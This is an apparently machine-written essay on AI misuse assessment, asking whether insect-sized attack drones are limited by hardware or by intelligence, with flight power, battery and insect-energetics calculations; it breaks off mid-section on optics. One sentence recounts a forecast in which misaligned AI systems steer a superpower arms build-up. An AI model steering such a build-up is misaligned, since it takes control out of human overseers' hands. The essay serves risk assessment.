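# Hardware-limited and intelligence-limited threats in AI misuse assessments: the case of micro air vehicles

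## The forecasts and the question they raise

A micro air vehicle (MAV) is an uncrewed aircraft small enough to fit in a hand, usually no more than about 15 cm across. The smallest ones, insect-scale robots, weigh roughly a gram or less and fly on wings a few centimetres long at most. Engineers have built such robots in laboratories for years. Since 2025 the robots have also appeared in forecasts of what advanced AI will make possible, as cheap weapons that fly in swarms. Anyone assessing AI misuse therefore has to ask whether a shortage of intelligence is what now keeps these weapons from existing. If know-how is missing, an AI system that designs superb drones could change a great deal quickly, but if a good enough battery or a factory is missing, the system changes little until someone supplies it.

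### Three forecasts

The most detailed forecast comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 that describes the arrival of superhuman AI step by step. In one of its two endings, the United States and China keep racing, and in the chapter for 2029 both countries have "swarms of insect-sized drones", along with bird-sized drones to hunt them.

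The better-known wording is narrower: *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, July 2025) says the scenario projects "mosquito-sized killer drones" from 2029. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was accepting the scenario's assumptions for the sake of argument, not forecasting that date himself. The word "mosquito" does not come from the 2029 chapter; he probably took it from the scenario's infographic, which he cites for other technologies of that year. The choice of insect matters because a mosquito weighs a few milligrams and a bumblebee worker around a fifth of a gram, so the two words describe machines that differ in mass by a factor of nearly a hundred.

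In *AI 2027*, the drones appear only after major advances in AI and robot manufacturing. By mid-2028, an AI far beyond the best humans in every field is directing factory construction in special economic zones, and by the end of that year the zones are producing a million new robots a month. The timing is also uncertain. In November 2025 the forecasters added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. If the AI arrives later, the drones presumably would too.

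The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons*, by Felix Choussat, who researches the geopolitics of AI at the Center for AI Safety, makes a much shorter argument for a similar machine. He argues that a drone the size of a bumblebee seems well within the limits of engineering, because bumblebees are themselves "self-navigating, self-propelled flying machines", and that AI systems that are good at robotics could then contribute to the physical design. Bumblebees do show that no law of nature forbids controlled flight at that size, but the argument also requires that someone can buy or build parts that perform like a bee's, which the existence of bees doesn't prove.

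Choussat (2026) had become more definite by July 2026, when he wrote in the online magazine AI Frontiers that drones the size of mosquitoes are "not only possible but inevitable". He argued that being ready for them matters more than whether they take 5, 10 or 15 years. Most of the essay is about larger machines. He wrote that fist-sized airframes, which already exist, would be dangerous enough, and he named energy as the main limit on small drones.

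These forecasts are similar, but they attribute the drones to different causes. In *AI 2027*, the drones result from superintelligence and an industrial mobilisation. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, they result from AI-assisted design. In the 2026 essay, Choussat thinks ordinary drone engineering and mass production will eventually deliver cheap swarms without special help from AI. If Choussat is right, AI can at most make the swarms arrive sooner, which is a weaker claim than that AI makes them possible.

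Official records can blur the same distinction. In June 2025, China's National University of Defence Technology showed a tiny flapping robot on state television. In *China Develops AI-Enabled Mosquito-Sized Military Drone* (2025), the OECD's incident monitor classified the robot as an AI hazard because of its autonomous flight and intended use in battlefield reconnaissance. The label means that the robot's use could plausibly lead to harm, though none had occurred. It may be fair for a news event, but it doesn't establish whether AI had much to do with what the robot could or couldn't do.

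### Threat models, uplift and the binding constraint

A misuse threat model describes who could cause which harm with an AI system, through which steps, and what now stops them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes misuse, in which the system follows its instructions and the user supplies the harmful aim, from misalignment. The drones in *AI 2027* fit this definition of misuse poorly, because misaligned AI systems are steering the arms build-up on both sides by the time the drones arrive. An assessor who copies that forecast into a misuse threat model replaces two mobilised superpowers with another actor, usually a much weaker one.

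Uplift is how much more an actor can do with an AI system than without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses assisted capability as a function of what the user can do unaided, what the AI can do, and the circumstances. The function is schematic and has no numbers, but it usefully allows for the possibility that assistance does not improve performance at all.

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual design, in which one group gets the model, a control group doesn't, and evaluators take the difference in performance as the model's contribution to risk. In one March 2026 trial, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley gave novices several frontier language models and compared their performance on biosecurity knowledge tasks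 with that of similar novices who had only internet search.

Such a trial measures performance on its own task, which is often a written one. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a large study comparing plans that non-experts wrote or revised with a model's help against a baseline of public tools alone. Some of the assisted plans earned ratings equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift in only one of the weapon domains it covered. According to the paper, earlier studies differ so much in baselines, scoring and the meaning of "non-expert" that their results are hard to compare. Even a confirmed result of this kind concerns plans, and a better plan brings people closer to carrying it out only if planning was what held them back.

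Company policies tend not to distinguish between hardware-limited and intelligence-limited threats. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's threshold, which a model crosses when its instruction gives "material uplift" that would let a non-expert "reliably produce" a weapon. The paper points out that the developer never defines material uplift. The threshold also implies that instruction leads to production, which is true for only some weapons.

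So an assessor needs to know the binding constraint, which is the requirement that stops a capability even when every other requirement is met. Binding constraints exist even where hardware hardly matters. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks cyberattacks into steps and asks experts how much AI would help at each. For gaining access to a network, the experts expected AI to be a real help with debugging and adapting known exploits. Some also argued that operational constraints, including the target's defences, would limit the gains however capable the model became. An assessor who looked only at the model's coding scores would miss these constraints.

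### Hardware-limited and intelligence-limited

A capability is hardware-limited if a maker with a perfect design and perfect control software still could not achieve it, because the parts, materials or factories do not exist or the maker cannot get them. It is intelligence-limited if the maker can already get the necessary hardware and lacks only the knowledge, design, software or planning.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the test works. Suppose a robot's battery holds 60 joules and today's best design draws 0.5 watts in flight. The robot can fly for 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 seconds. If the best design anyone could ever make from today's parts drew 0.2 watts, it could fly for 300 seconds. A four-minute flight is then intelligence-limited, because the battery is sufficient and only the design falls short. A ten-minute flight is hardware-limited, because it would take 120 joules even with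 the best possible design, so even a brilliant AI engineer could not achieve it by improving the design alone.

In practice, the 0.2 is hard to estimate. Nobody has the perfect design, so an assessor must judge how good it could be from theory, prototypes, or animals that already perform the same task. Much of the disagreement over insect-sized drones is about this figure, though few of the people disagreeing state it as a number.

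It also helps to split "hardware" further, because different things remove different obstacles.

| Kind of limit | What is missing | What would lift it | Example in small aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical bound | Nothing anyone could supply; the laws of nature rule the task out | Only a change of task | The least power that wings of a given size need to hold up a given mass |
| Component limit | A good enough part; the best yet built falls short | Research on the part, with time to build and test it | The specific energy of a battery (energy stored per kilogram), or the strength of an actuator (the part that turns stored energy into motion) |
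| Manufacture and supply | A way to make or buy the part, in the numbers required | Factories, tools, skilled hands, a willing seller | Wings and joints that only a specialised laboratory can make |
| Design knowledge | A design, a control program or a plan | Expertise, from people or from AI | Software that keeps a very light robot upright |

A capability that lacks only design knowledge is intelligence-limited. A capability held back by a physical bound, a component limit or a shortage of manufacture and supply is hardware-limited, though the prospects of overcoming these three limits are very different. Physical bounds never move, so faster research only reaches them sooner. *AI 2027* says of research on algorithms that if ordinary research would run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, research a hundred times faster would run into the same limits after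 18 to 36 days.

The contested limits are those set by components such as batteries, because inventing a better battery is partly intellectual work. AI could therefore help to lift a limit that a finished drone design cannot, and a capability that is hardware-limited this year could arrive later partly because of AI. A user can get design knowledge from a model in an afternoon, whereas a new battery has to go through laboratories and production lines first. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, makes a related distinction between bottlenecks that slow the progress of AI itself and bottlenecks that slow AI's effect on the economy, such as the time it takes to build a factory.

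*AI and Cheap Weapons* also makes a version of this distinction. Choussat is particularly concerned about weapons whose cost lies mostly in technical expertise, because AI can increasingly supply it. He puts cyberweapons almost entirely in this group and leaves nuclear weapons out, because enrichment and large-scale industry would still be expensive even if expertise were free. This is sensible, but it makes his discussion of the bumblebee drone a few paragraphs later seem thin, because he never considers whether the drone belongs in the group.

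A deeper worry about any such sorting is that people may mistake ignorance for a hardware limit. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a history in which there was an easy way to make nuclear weapons. The weapons in that world would have been intelligence-limited, but before the discovery every expert would have said that they depended on heavy industry. Choussat, in another post, thinks Bostrom's hypothesis is probably right, and expects that large amounts of AI labour applied to basic science will quickly expose many cheap routes to destructive weapons. Nobody can rule this out in general. For a particular machine, though, one can ask how far the best existing design is from the physical limit, and a small gap leaves little room for an unexpected improvement.

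### Task, actor and date

A verdict of "hardware-limited" means little without a task, an actor and a date. For the invented robot above, a ten-minute flight is hardware-limited but a four-minute flight is not. If the maker can buy only a 30-joule battery, the four-minute flight becomes hardware-limited too, because 30 joules at 0.2 watts last 150 seconds. Once shops sell a 120-joule battery of the same weight, the ten-minute flight becomes a design problem.

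"Flight" alone is too loosely defined a task. Many small robots fly on power from a wire, or rely on cameras on the laboratory wall to track their position. Power autonomy means flight on energy carried or gathered on board, with no wire or beam. Sensory autonomy means flight using only onboard sensors and computing. A robot can have either without the other, but a forecast of useful drones assumes both, and usually also assumes that the drones can fly outdoors with some payload. For the question of limits, a payload is just mass to lift, and the robot has only a few grams to divide between it and the battery.

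The actor matters as much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the extra harm from attackers who have access to a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and sorts the attackers into five tiers. For the lower three, it assumes that the model raises the success rate of attempts. For the top two, which include nation-state operations, it keeps the AI-assisted success rate close to zero because it considers such operations dependent on rare access to targets, long-term stealth and strategic intent, and does not assume that the model supplies these. These are modelling assumptions, not findings, but they show that an assessment can reach opposite conclusions about the same AI system depending on who uses it.

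The ordering can reverse for hardware. A state with precision manufacturing may lack only a design, while a small group gains little from a design because it has no factory. Choussat expects the first fully autonomous drones to come from countries with both a precision manufacturing base and frontier AI, and names the United States and China. He also argues that ordinary consumer supply chains make it hard to keep drone parts from anyone. That is plausible for fist-sized machines built from commodity parts, but much less obvious for a robot whose actuators aren't sold commercially.

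### Size classes

Three classes of small aircraft are worth keeping apart, and mass divides them better than length does.

The first class is machines that weigh tens of grams, which armies buy today. One example is the Black Hornet, a palm-sized reconnaissance helicopter from Norway. Choussat gives its mass as 30 g and its flight time as about half an hour, and ZME Science reports that NATO forces already use it.

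The next aircraft weigh about a gram. They are light enough to count as insect-scale, but they have several times the mass of a bumblebee to divide between battery, motors and electronics. This makes them natural candidates for a compromise between a working drone and an insect.

The forecasts point to robots weighing less than a gram. The Chinese robot of June 2025 is the example most often in the news, and its published figures conflict. *Insect-Sized Microdrones* (Giordano and DiEuliis, 2025) gives a length of about 2 cm and a mass of 0.3 g, while *China Unveils Mosquito Drones for Espionage* (Science Space Robots, 2025) gives 2 by 3 cm and under 0.2 g. By either account, "mosquito-sized" understates its size, since 0.3 g is roughly the weight of a hundred mosquitoes and a hundredth of the weight of a Black Hornet. *Invisible Systems, Visible Consequences* (Bluth) describes the niche of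 very small drones as closeness, persistence and low visibility, and not endurance or payload. The distinction between persistence and endurance seems odd unless persistence includes sitting still, since a robot must keep using energy to stay in the air.

Small aircraft make a good test case because people can build them and measure how they perform. Engineers routinely publish a robot's weight and power draw, along with how long it flew and whether a wire was attached. Military programmes may hold better results in secret, and a television demonstration is not a measurement. Even so, the evidence is much more direct than for biological weapons, where evaluators have to use stand-ins such as knowledge tests, written plans or laboratory exercises on harmless material, because nobody can responsibly build the weapon to see whether it works.

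## Theory: the power and energy that small flight needs

A hovering aircraft stays up by pushing air downwards. It has to keep pushing new air, so it uses power the whole time. How long a small robot can hover depends on that power and on the energy it carries. Mechanics sets a minimum for the power, and chemistry limits how much energy a gram of battery can hold. Today's insect-scale robots are far from both limits, so their short flights must be due to their parts and design.

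### The ideal power to hover

The minimum comes from momentum theory, which treats a rotor as a thin disc that speeds up the air passing through it. Air starts at rest above the disc, passes through it at a speed v, and leaves below in a faster stream at a speed w. If the air has density ρ and the disc has area A, a mass of air ρAv passes through each second. The thrust T equals the momentum this air gains each second, so T = ρAvw. The power P equals the kinetic energy the air gains each second, which is ½ρAvw². The disc also does work at a rate of thrust times speed, Tv = ρAv²w. These two expressions for the power agree only if w = 2v. The thrust is then 2ρAv², which makes v = √(T / 2ρA), and so

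P = Tv = T^1.5 / √(2ρA)

*Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (2021) uses the same formula for drones with several rotors and divides the result by the propellers' efficiency. For flapping wings, the disc is roughly the area the wings sweep.

A craft of 1 g with a disc of 20 cm², a circle about 5 cm across, needs a thrust of 0.0098 newtons to hover. Air at sea level has a density of 1.225 kg per cubic metre, so the craft must push air through the disc at 1.4 metres per second, which ideally takes 14 milliwatts (mW) of power. If there were no other losses and 30% of the craft's mass were a small battery of the kind that robots this size carry today, it could hover for more than two hours.

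Shrinking the craft also reduces the ideal power it needs per gram. If every length falls to a tenth and the shape stays the same, the mass falls to a thousandth and the disc area to a hundredth. Thrust to the power of 1.5 varies as length to the power of 4.5, and the square root of the area varies as length, so the ideal power, which is proportional to their ratio, varies as length to the power of 3.5. Mass varies as length cubed, so power per gram varies as the square root of length. The 1 g craft needs 14 mW per gram, while craft of the same shape would need 44 mW per gram at 1 kg and 4.4 mW per gram at 1 mg.

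Real aircraft differ in shape, which can affect the power they need per gram more than size does. In *Unmanned Vertical Take-off and Landing (VTOL) Propulsion*, a report for the US Army, Edmonds and Stringer (2020) calculated the ideal power for a DJI Phantom 3, a camera drone of 1.3 kg, and for a Robinson R-22 helicopter of 620 kg. Their figures work out at about 55 and 72 mW per gram. The gap is smaller than the formula gives for craft of equal shape because the helicopter has a large rotor for its weight. They also considered a hypothetical 450 kg drone with four rotors, each less than a metre across, which would need about 260 mW per gram. Small craft avoid such high power needs because weight falls faster than rotor disc area as size decreases.

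So the work of moving air isn't what stops small flyers. If anything, it favours them.

### What raises the real figure

Some of the extra power goes into drag on the wings or blades. This drag depends on the Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the flow. The Reynolds number equals the wing's speed times its width from front to back, divided by the air's kinematic viscosity, which is about 0.000015 square metres per second. *Aerodynamics of Rotor Blades for Quadrotors* (2016) uses the example of a blade tip 1 cm wide moving at 52 metres per second, which has a Reynolds number of about 35,000, and describes even this value as low. An insect-scale wing 5 mm wide moving at 5 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 1,700. At such values, air friction uses a larger share of the power, and a wing produces more drag for the same lift.

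*Future Mesh-Networked Pico Air Vehicles*, a 2017 design study by Drew, Kilberg and Pister, cites a glider wing with a 10 cm span whose lift was five to ten times its drag. An airliner's lift is nearly 20 times its drag. The study also reports that ordinary propeller designs begin to lose flight time and stability at the centimetre scale.

Engineers summarise these aerodynamic losses in the figure of merit, the ideal hover power divided by the power the propeller actually uses. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* gives 0.5 to 0.7 for typical propellers. Small rotors often fall below 0.5, according to *Wing-Rotor Aerodynamic Interactions in Small UAVs During Hover and Cruise* (2026). The propeller and wing in that paper together reached at most 0.43. With a figure of merit of 0.4, the 1 g craft needs 35 mW at the wings instead of the ideal 14 mW.

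A bigger loss comes from the actuator. Electric motors work very well in larger drones, but *Design, Characterization, and Liftoff of an Insect-Scale Soft Robotic Dragonfly* explains that they don't suit robots below a gram because, at the millimetre scale, their power per gram drops quickly and friction rises. Builders of the smallest robots have therefore turned to other actuators, including piezoelectric ones, which are thin strips of ceramic that bend under a voltage. These strips work well at small sizes but turn only part of their electrical energy into motion.

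Piezoelectric strips also need high voltages. A lithium battery cell supplies about 3.7 volts, while a strip in a flying robot typically needs 200 to 300. The robot has to carry a circuit that raises the voltage, which adds mass and wastes energy. The waste is worse than the circuit's efficiency rating suggests, because the strip returns some of the energy it receives, and the circuit loses energy in both directions. For example, if the circuit sends ten units of energy to the strip on each stroke, one unit may become motion while nine come back for the next stroke. A circuit that loses 5% in each direction then wastes almost one unit, about as much as the useful work.

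Some researchers have tried to solve this by improving the battery. The University of Illinois' *Novel design helps develop powerful microbatteries* describes a tiny battery that combines high power with high stored energy and whose intended uses include insect-sized robots. It supplies 9 volts, so a circuit doesn't have to raise the voltage as much, though the increase is still large if the actuator needs 200 volts.

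Finally, some parts don't shrink with the airframe. *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) reports that the robot's mass could not be scaled with the cube of its wing length, as intended, because the servos, control board and battery came only in certain sizes. The paper presents this as a feature of that robot and not as a general law, but the problem gets worse as robots get lighter. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a 984 mg robot whose drive circuit alone weighs 173 mg, nearly as much as a bumblebee.

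These losses multiply. If the 1 g craft needs 35 mW at the wings, its actuators turn a fifth of their electrical power into motion, and its circuit delivers half the power it draws from the battery, then the battery has to supply 350 mW, 25 times the ideal figure. The two efficiencies are invented for illustration, but the total is realistic. Lu and colleagues' robot draws about 400 mW, and the artificial muscles of a 1.29 g robot in *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (2026) draw 2.04 W.

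### An energy model of a whole robot

Improving one part of a robot this small can easily make the whole robot worse. A more efficient circuit, for example, may be heavier and leave less room for the battery. To account for this, Karpelson, Whitney and colleagues at Harvard modeled all the parts together in *Energetics of Flapping-Wing Robotic Insects* (2010). They based the model on the Harvard Microrobotic Fly, which has two wings and a piezoelectric actuator. No insect-scale robot that could hover had yet flown without external power, and they wanted to know which masses and wingbeat frequencies would give the longest flight.

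Their basic equation is

flight time = battery energy × η_e × η_a × η_m / P_aero

P_aero is the mechanical power that the wings need to hold the robot up. The electronics deliver a fraction η_e of the battery's energy to the actuator, the actuator turns a fraction η_a of that into motion, and the transmission passes a fraction η_m of the motion's energy to the wings. The transmission is the easiest of the three to make efficient. The Harvard robots use flexible polymer joints instead of gears, and these joints are over 90% efficient.

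To find P_aero, Karpelson and colleagues divided each wing into strips and calculated the forces on each strip from earlier experiments with scaled-up wings. They fixed the shape of the wings and the stroke, with a sweep of 120 degrees and a tilt of 45 degrees in mid-stroke. They also assumed that springiness in the actuator and joints returns all the energy that goes into accelerating the wings back and forth, which is generous. The results followed two simple scaling laws, where f is the wingbeat frequency and L is the lift:

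P_aero ∝ f^0.5 × L^1.25

wing area ∝ f^−1 × L^0.5

For a given lift, a robot that flaps twice as fast can have wings half the size, but it needs 41% more power. Large, slow wings therefore need less power, but they require a heavier actuator, because a piezoelectric strip of a given mass delivers a limited amount of energy per stroke, and making fewer strokes per second lowers its power output. The best design is a compromise between low power and a light actuator.

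The scaling laws also agree with momentum theory. If a robot shrinks without changing shape, the second law requires its wingbeat frequency to rise as one over the square root of length. Substituting this into the first law makes power vary as length to the power of 3.5, as it does for the ideal disc. Power per gram therefore falls as the robot gets smaller, even with drag included, at least while the force measurements behind the model still apply. Living insects suggest that those measurements may eventually stop applying as size decreases. *Adaptations in wing morphology rather than wingbeat kinematics enable flight*, a study of hoverflies, links flight in the smaller species to disproportionately large wings, which offset the decline in flapping propulsion at small sizes.

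The mass budget is tighter. Karpelson and colleagues counted everything except the wings, actuator and battery as payload, including the airframe and electronics. They assumed that this payload was a fixed 20 mg, for items such as sensors and control chips, plus 25% of the robot's total mass. The fixed 20 mg makes very small robots perform badly in the model. It is also several times the mass of a mosquito, so under these assumptions a mosquito-sized robot is impossible even without a battery.

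They assumed a battery that stores 450 kilojoules per kilogram (kJ/kg), or 125 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg), and electronics that are 70% efficient. Some of their values included improvements that they expected but hadn't yet achieved. The figure for the electronics looks optimistic in hindsight, because Lu and colleagues' circuit reached about 45% sixteen years later.

The last assumption concerns how a battery's capacity depends on how fast it empties. Lithium batteries deliver less of their rated energy when they empty quickly, as they do in a hovering robot. Engineers express the speed as a C-rate, where a battery empties in an hour at 1C and in six minutes at 10C. Karpelson and colleagues assumed full capacity at 1C, falling linearly to zero at 30C. They based this on the ratings of commercial batteries and warned that the real relationship may not be linear.

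The best design in the model weighs 135 mg and flaps its wings 146 times per second. The battery and actuator each make up 30% of its mass, the proportional payload 25% and the fixed payload 15%, while the wings weigh almost nothing. Its mass, wingbeat and wing area are similar to those of a fly or a bee. It can stay airborne for about 18 seconds, but Karpelson and colleagues gave it only enough lift to carry its own weight, so it has none left for climbing or manoeuvring.

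Under the straight-line rule, an 18-second flight means the battery is emptying at about 26C and delivering only 13% of its rated energy. If it delivered all of that energy at the same rate, it would last well over two minutes. The result is also very sensitive to power. A robot with the same battery that needed a fifth less power would empty it at 21C and fly for nearly a minute, three times as long. The short flight time is therefore due more to the discharge rule than to the amount of energy stored, and the exact number of seconds is not very reliable.

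Newer cells lose less capacity at high discharge rates. Lu and colleagues' 10 milliamp-hour battery supplied the take-off current of 100 to 125 milliamps for 280 seconds. At that rate, 10C to 12.5C, the straight-line rule predicts that a cell will deliver 60 to 69% of its capacity, but this one delivered roughly 78 to 97%. This is one reason their robot flew for over four minutes, though it also weighs seven times as much as the 2010 design.

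### Which improvement helps most

Karpelson and colleagues varied each assumption in turn and scored the results with dots, which appear below as numbers from 1 (low) to 4 (high).

| Part | Value assumed in 2010 | Known limit | Effect on flight time | Room to improve | Feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aerodynamic efficiency | From the wing model | Some hovering insects need only 16 W/kg | 4 | 3 | 3 |
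| Efficiency of electronics | 70% | 75–80% at the voltages then in use | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Battery specific energy | 450 kJ/kg | 3,600 to 18,700 kJ/kg, depending on the chemistry | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Actuator energy | 3 J/kg | 4 J/kg for the same material used in the same way | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Proportional payload | 25% of total mass | About 20% of total mass for all payload | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Fixed payload | 20 mg | Included in the 20% above | 1 | 1 | 1 |

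Better wings help most because their benefits accumulate. Wings that need less power allow a smaller actuator and lighter electronics, which leaves room for a larger battery that discharges more slowly. Better electronics have a similar effect, but they had little room left to improve, and raising their efficiency from 70% to 80% saves only an eighth of the battery's power. Each step of improvement in batteries had a weaker effect, but far more steps were available.

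Wing performance depends largely on design, so a good enough designer, human or AI, could presumably improve wings using existing materials. Better batteries and actuators require someone to develop and make new parts. By the 2010 scores, the most valuable single improvement, better wings, is therefore intelligence-limited, while the one with the most room for progress is hardware-limited.

The paper also gives a simple rule for trading mass against efficiency. Designers should reject a change if it lowers the product of the battery's mass and the total efficiency from battery to wing, because the battery would then run out sooner. For example, if a designer replaces 4 mg of a robot's 40 mg battery with circuitry, overall efficiency must rise by at least 11% to break even (such as from 20% to about 22%).

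### How much energy a battery can hold

Full-sized batteries have improved a lot since 2010. *Cell Energy Density Roadmap to 2035* (Nigel, 2026) collects published figures for 541 cells. The best conventional lithium-ion cell in production stores 351 Wh/kg, and the best next-generation cell for electric cars stores 381 Wh/kg, about three times what Karpelson and colleagues assumed. Every car-sized cell at 450 to 500 Wh/kg is still a pre-production sample. For 2035, Nigel projects 360 to 410 Wh/kg for conventional cells and 440 to 560 Wh/kg for the next generation, steady progress that would not transform a robot's flight time.

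The best laboratory cells store much more energy per kilogram than factory-made ones. In February 2026, a Chinese team reported a lithium-metal cell with more than 700 Wh/kg in *Nature* (ESS News, *Chinese team reports hydrofluorocarbon electrolyte for 700 Wh/kg lithium battery*, 2026). Nankai University, whose chemists helped lead the work, attributes the figure partly to a new solvent that lets the cell work with very little electrolyte.

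A single-use battery can store still more energy per gram, since it doesn't have to be rechargeable. One from the Dalian Institute of Chemical Physics stores over 750 Wh/kg when discharged slowly, according to 孙 (2026), *科学家开发出高能量密度金属锂一次电池*, a report in China Science Daily. It delivers 656 Wh/kg at 1C and can sustain a discharge of 4C. The developers name drones and robots among its uses, and their pilot line can make ten tonnes of its cathode material a year. A robot like Lu and colleagues' would need less than 2C from such a battery, because a cell that stores more energy per gram can supply the same power at a lower C-rate. If someone could make a 350 mg version with the same performance, the robot could fly for about half an hour.

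High energy density is hard to achieve in a cell small enough for these robots. The Dalian cell has 2,500 times the capacity of the one in Lu and colleagues' robot. Every cell needs a sealed case and metal foils to carry the current, and these make up a much larger share of the mass in a tiny cell. Lu and colleagues' 350 mg cell works out at about 106 Wh/kg, less than a third of the best production figure and slightly below the value that Karpelson and colleagues assumed in 2010. Better packaging would help. Penn Engineering describes a microbattery, light enough for an insect to carry, in which these foils also serve as the case. Its developers report four times the energy density of earlier microbatteries.

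A battery must also supply enough power and enough energy from the same mass, a requirement that is easy to overlook in a paper design. Drew and colleagues proposed a 216 mg aeroplane driven by ion thrusters, which push air with a strong electric field and need about 1,000 volts. They chose a 40 mg battery because it could supply the necessary 40 mW, and they gave a flight time of one hour. An hour at 40 mW takes 144 joules, so the battery would have to store 1,000 Wh/kg, more than two and a half times as much as the best cell in production today.

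The theoretical ceilings are much higher. Karpelson and colleagues list more than 3.6 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg) for small fuel cells, 5.9 for lithium batteries with silicon nanowires, and 18.7 for lithium-air batteries, which take in oxygen as they discharge. These are roughly 1,000, 1,600 and 5,200 Wh/kg, the unit battery makers use. The energy of the chemical reaction sets a physical limit, and no finished product will reach these figures because a working cell also carries the weight of its case, foils and electrolyte.

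Animals use fuels with similar energy density. Burning sugar releases about 16 MJ/kg, and burning fat releases about 38 MJ/kg. Like a lithium-air battery, an animal takes oxygen from the air, so it doesn't have to carry its own. Sugar stores about 40 times as much energy per gram as Lu and colleagues' cell and about 12 times as much as the best cell in production.

### What insects show

In *Energetics of free and tethered flight in bumblebees (Bombus terrestris, Linnaeus 1758)*, Senior, Tickle and colleagues (2025) measured the power that bumblebees use to fly. They flew worker bees in a sealed wind tunnel and calculated the bees' power from the carbon dioxide they gave off. Hovering bees used an average of 559 watts per kilogram (W/kg) of body mass, with a range from 367 to 846. Earlier studies had found 410 to 435. Senior and colleagues think their figure is higher because they counted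 only time in the air, whereas an important earlier study had included buzzing and walking.

A hovering bumblebee turns only about 8 to 9.5% of its fuel energy into useful mechanical power, according to Senior and colleagues, who compared their measurements with earlier estimates of the mechanical power of bumblebee flight. At that efficiency, its muscles deliver about 45 to 53 W/kg of body mass. The ideal power for a 188 mg bee with a 25 mm wingspan, if its wings swept a full circle, is about 12 W/kg. Even after many millions of years of evolution, a bumblebee's wings use about four times the ideal power. A perfect wing could in principle save most of that, but no flying animal or machine offers a model for building one.

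Some robots already compare well with the bee in power use per unit mass. Lu and colleagues' robot draws about 410 W/kg from its battery, less than a bee uses, but the robot's wingspan is nearly three times the bee's, which makes hovering easier. The 1.29 g robot with artificial muscles draws nearly three times as much power per gram as the bee. The robots that Karpelson and colleagues modelled in 2010 also used more power than insects of the same mass, but less than ten times as much. Robots differ from insects much more in energy storage than in power use.

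Insects also have a lot of strength to spare. *Paradoxes of Hymenoptera flight muscles, extreme machines* reports that bees' and wasps' flight muscles contract 200 to 230 times a second and that wasps can carry prey weighing up to 150% of their own mass. Bumblebees can fly in air less than a third as dense as at sea level. Hovering in air that thin takes at least 1.7 times the ideal power needed at sea level, according to the hover formula.

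AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, compared the energy that animals and machines use to fly a given distance, to see how human engineering compares with evolution and get a clue to how human attempts to build minds might fare. *Flights of wonder* concludes that "Evolution mostly won". A monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 km on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, not counting help from the wind. That is roughly 2 kJ, and Lu and colleagues' type of battery would have to weigh more than 5 g to hold it, about ten times as much as the butterfly. The machine that flew furthest per joule was a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel.

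These comparisons favour gliding and efficient cruising, so they are a poor guide to hovering. However, the winning aeroplane burned liquid fuel, which holds even more energy per gram than fat.

### The verdict on the bumblebee argument

Suppose a bee-sized robot gives 30% of its mass to its battery or fuel, as in the 2010 design, and draws 559 W/kg, as a hovering bumblebee does. Its flight time is then 30% of the specific energy of the battery or fuel divided by 559 W/kg, whatever the robot weighs.

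| Energy store | Specific energy | Time in hover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lu and colleagues' 350 mg cell | 0.38 MJ/kg | 3 minutes |
| Best cell in production, full-sized | 1.4 MJ/kg | 12 minutes |
| Nankai University's laboratory cell, full-sized | 2.5 MJ/kg | 23 minutes |
| Silicon nanowire battery, theoretical ceiling | 5.9 MJ/kg | 53 minutes |
| Sugar, as a bee burns it | 16 MJ/kg | 2 hours 20 minutes |
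| Lithium-air battery, theoretical ceiling | 18.7 MJ/kg | 2 hours 50 minutes |

The flight times are optimistic for batteries because they ignore the energy lost at high discharge rates. A bee-sized robot would also need a battery of about 56 mg, much smaller than any of the cells in the table. The times also depend on a robot with a fifth of the mass of Lu and colleagues' robot matching a bee's power use, which none of the results here show is possible.

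Choussat is therefore right, as far as physics goes, that a bumblebee-sized drone is within the limits of engineering. A bee hovers with its energy and sensors on board and lift to spare. The theory also gives no sign of a physical limit at that size, since the ideal power needed per gram falls as a flyer gets smaller, and at least one battery chemistry could in theory store more energy per gram than sugar.

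The argument does not settle whether anyone can build the machine. A bee runs on fuel that no robot of its size can yet use, and it grows its own muscles, wings and nerves and needs no high-voltage circuit or battery case. An engineer has to find or invent a part for each job, and most of the parts available today were developed for larger devices. To fly for a few minutes, a robot with the mass of a bee may need mainly lighter electronics and a very good design. To fly for ten minutes, it would need a microbattery nearly as good as the best car battery. No cell now in production or reported from a laboratory could keep it flying for an hour, unless it used far less power than a bee. A better wing could lengthen these times by a factor of perhaps two or three, and research on batteries, with or without AI, could lengthen them further. With today's cells, though, an hour-long hover at that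 size is hardware-limited by a wide margin.

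## Theory: seeing, computing, communicating and flying in wind

The forecasts assume large numbers of drones that can find their way outdoors. Each drone must therefore see, compute, exchange messages and cope with wind using the same few grams and milliwatts that keep it flying. Better software helps with all four, but it helps much more with computing than with the others.

### Seeing

Light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening, so even a perfect lens turns a point of light into a small blurred disc. This effect, diffraction, sets the smallest angle θ (in radians) that a lens of diameter D can resolve in light of wavelength λ:

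θ = 1.22 λ / D

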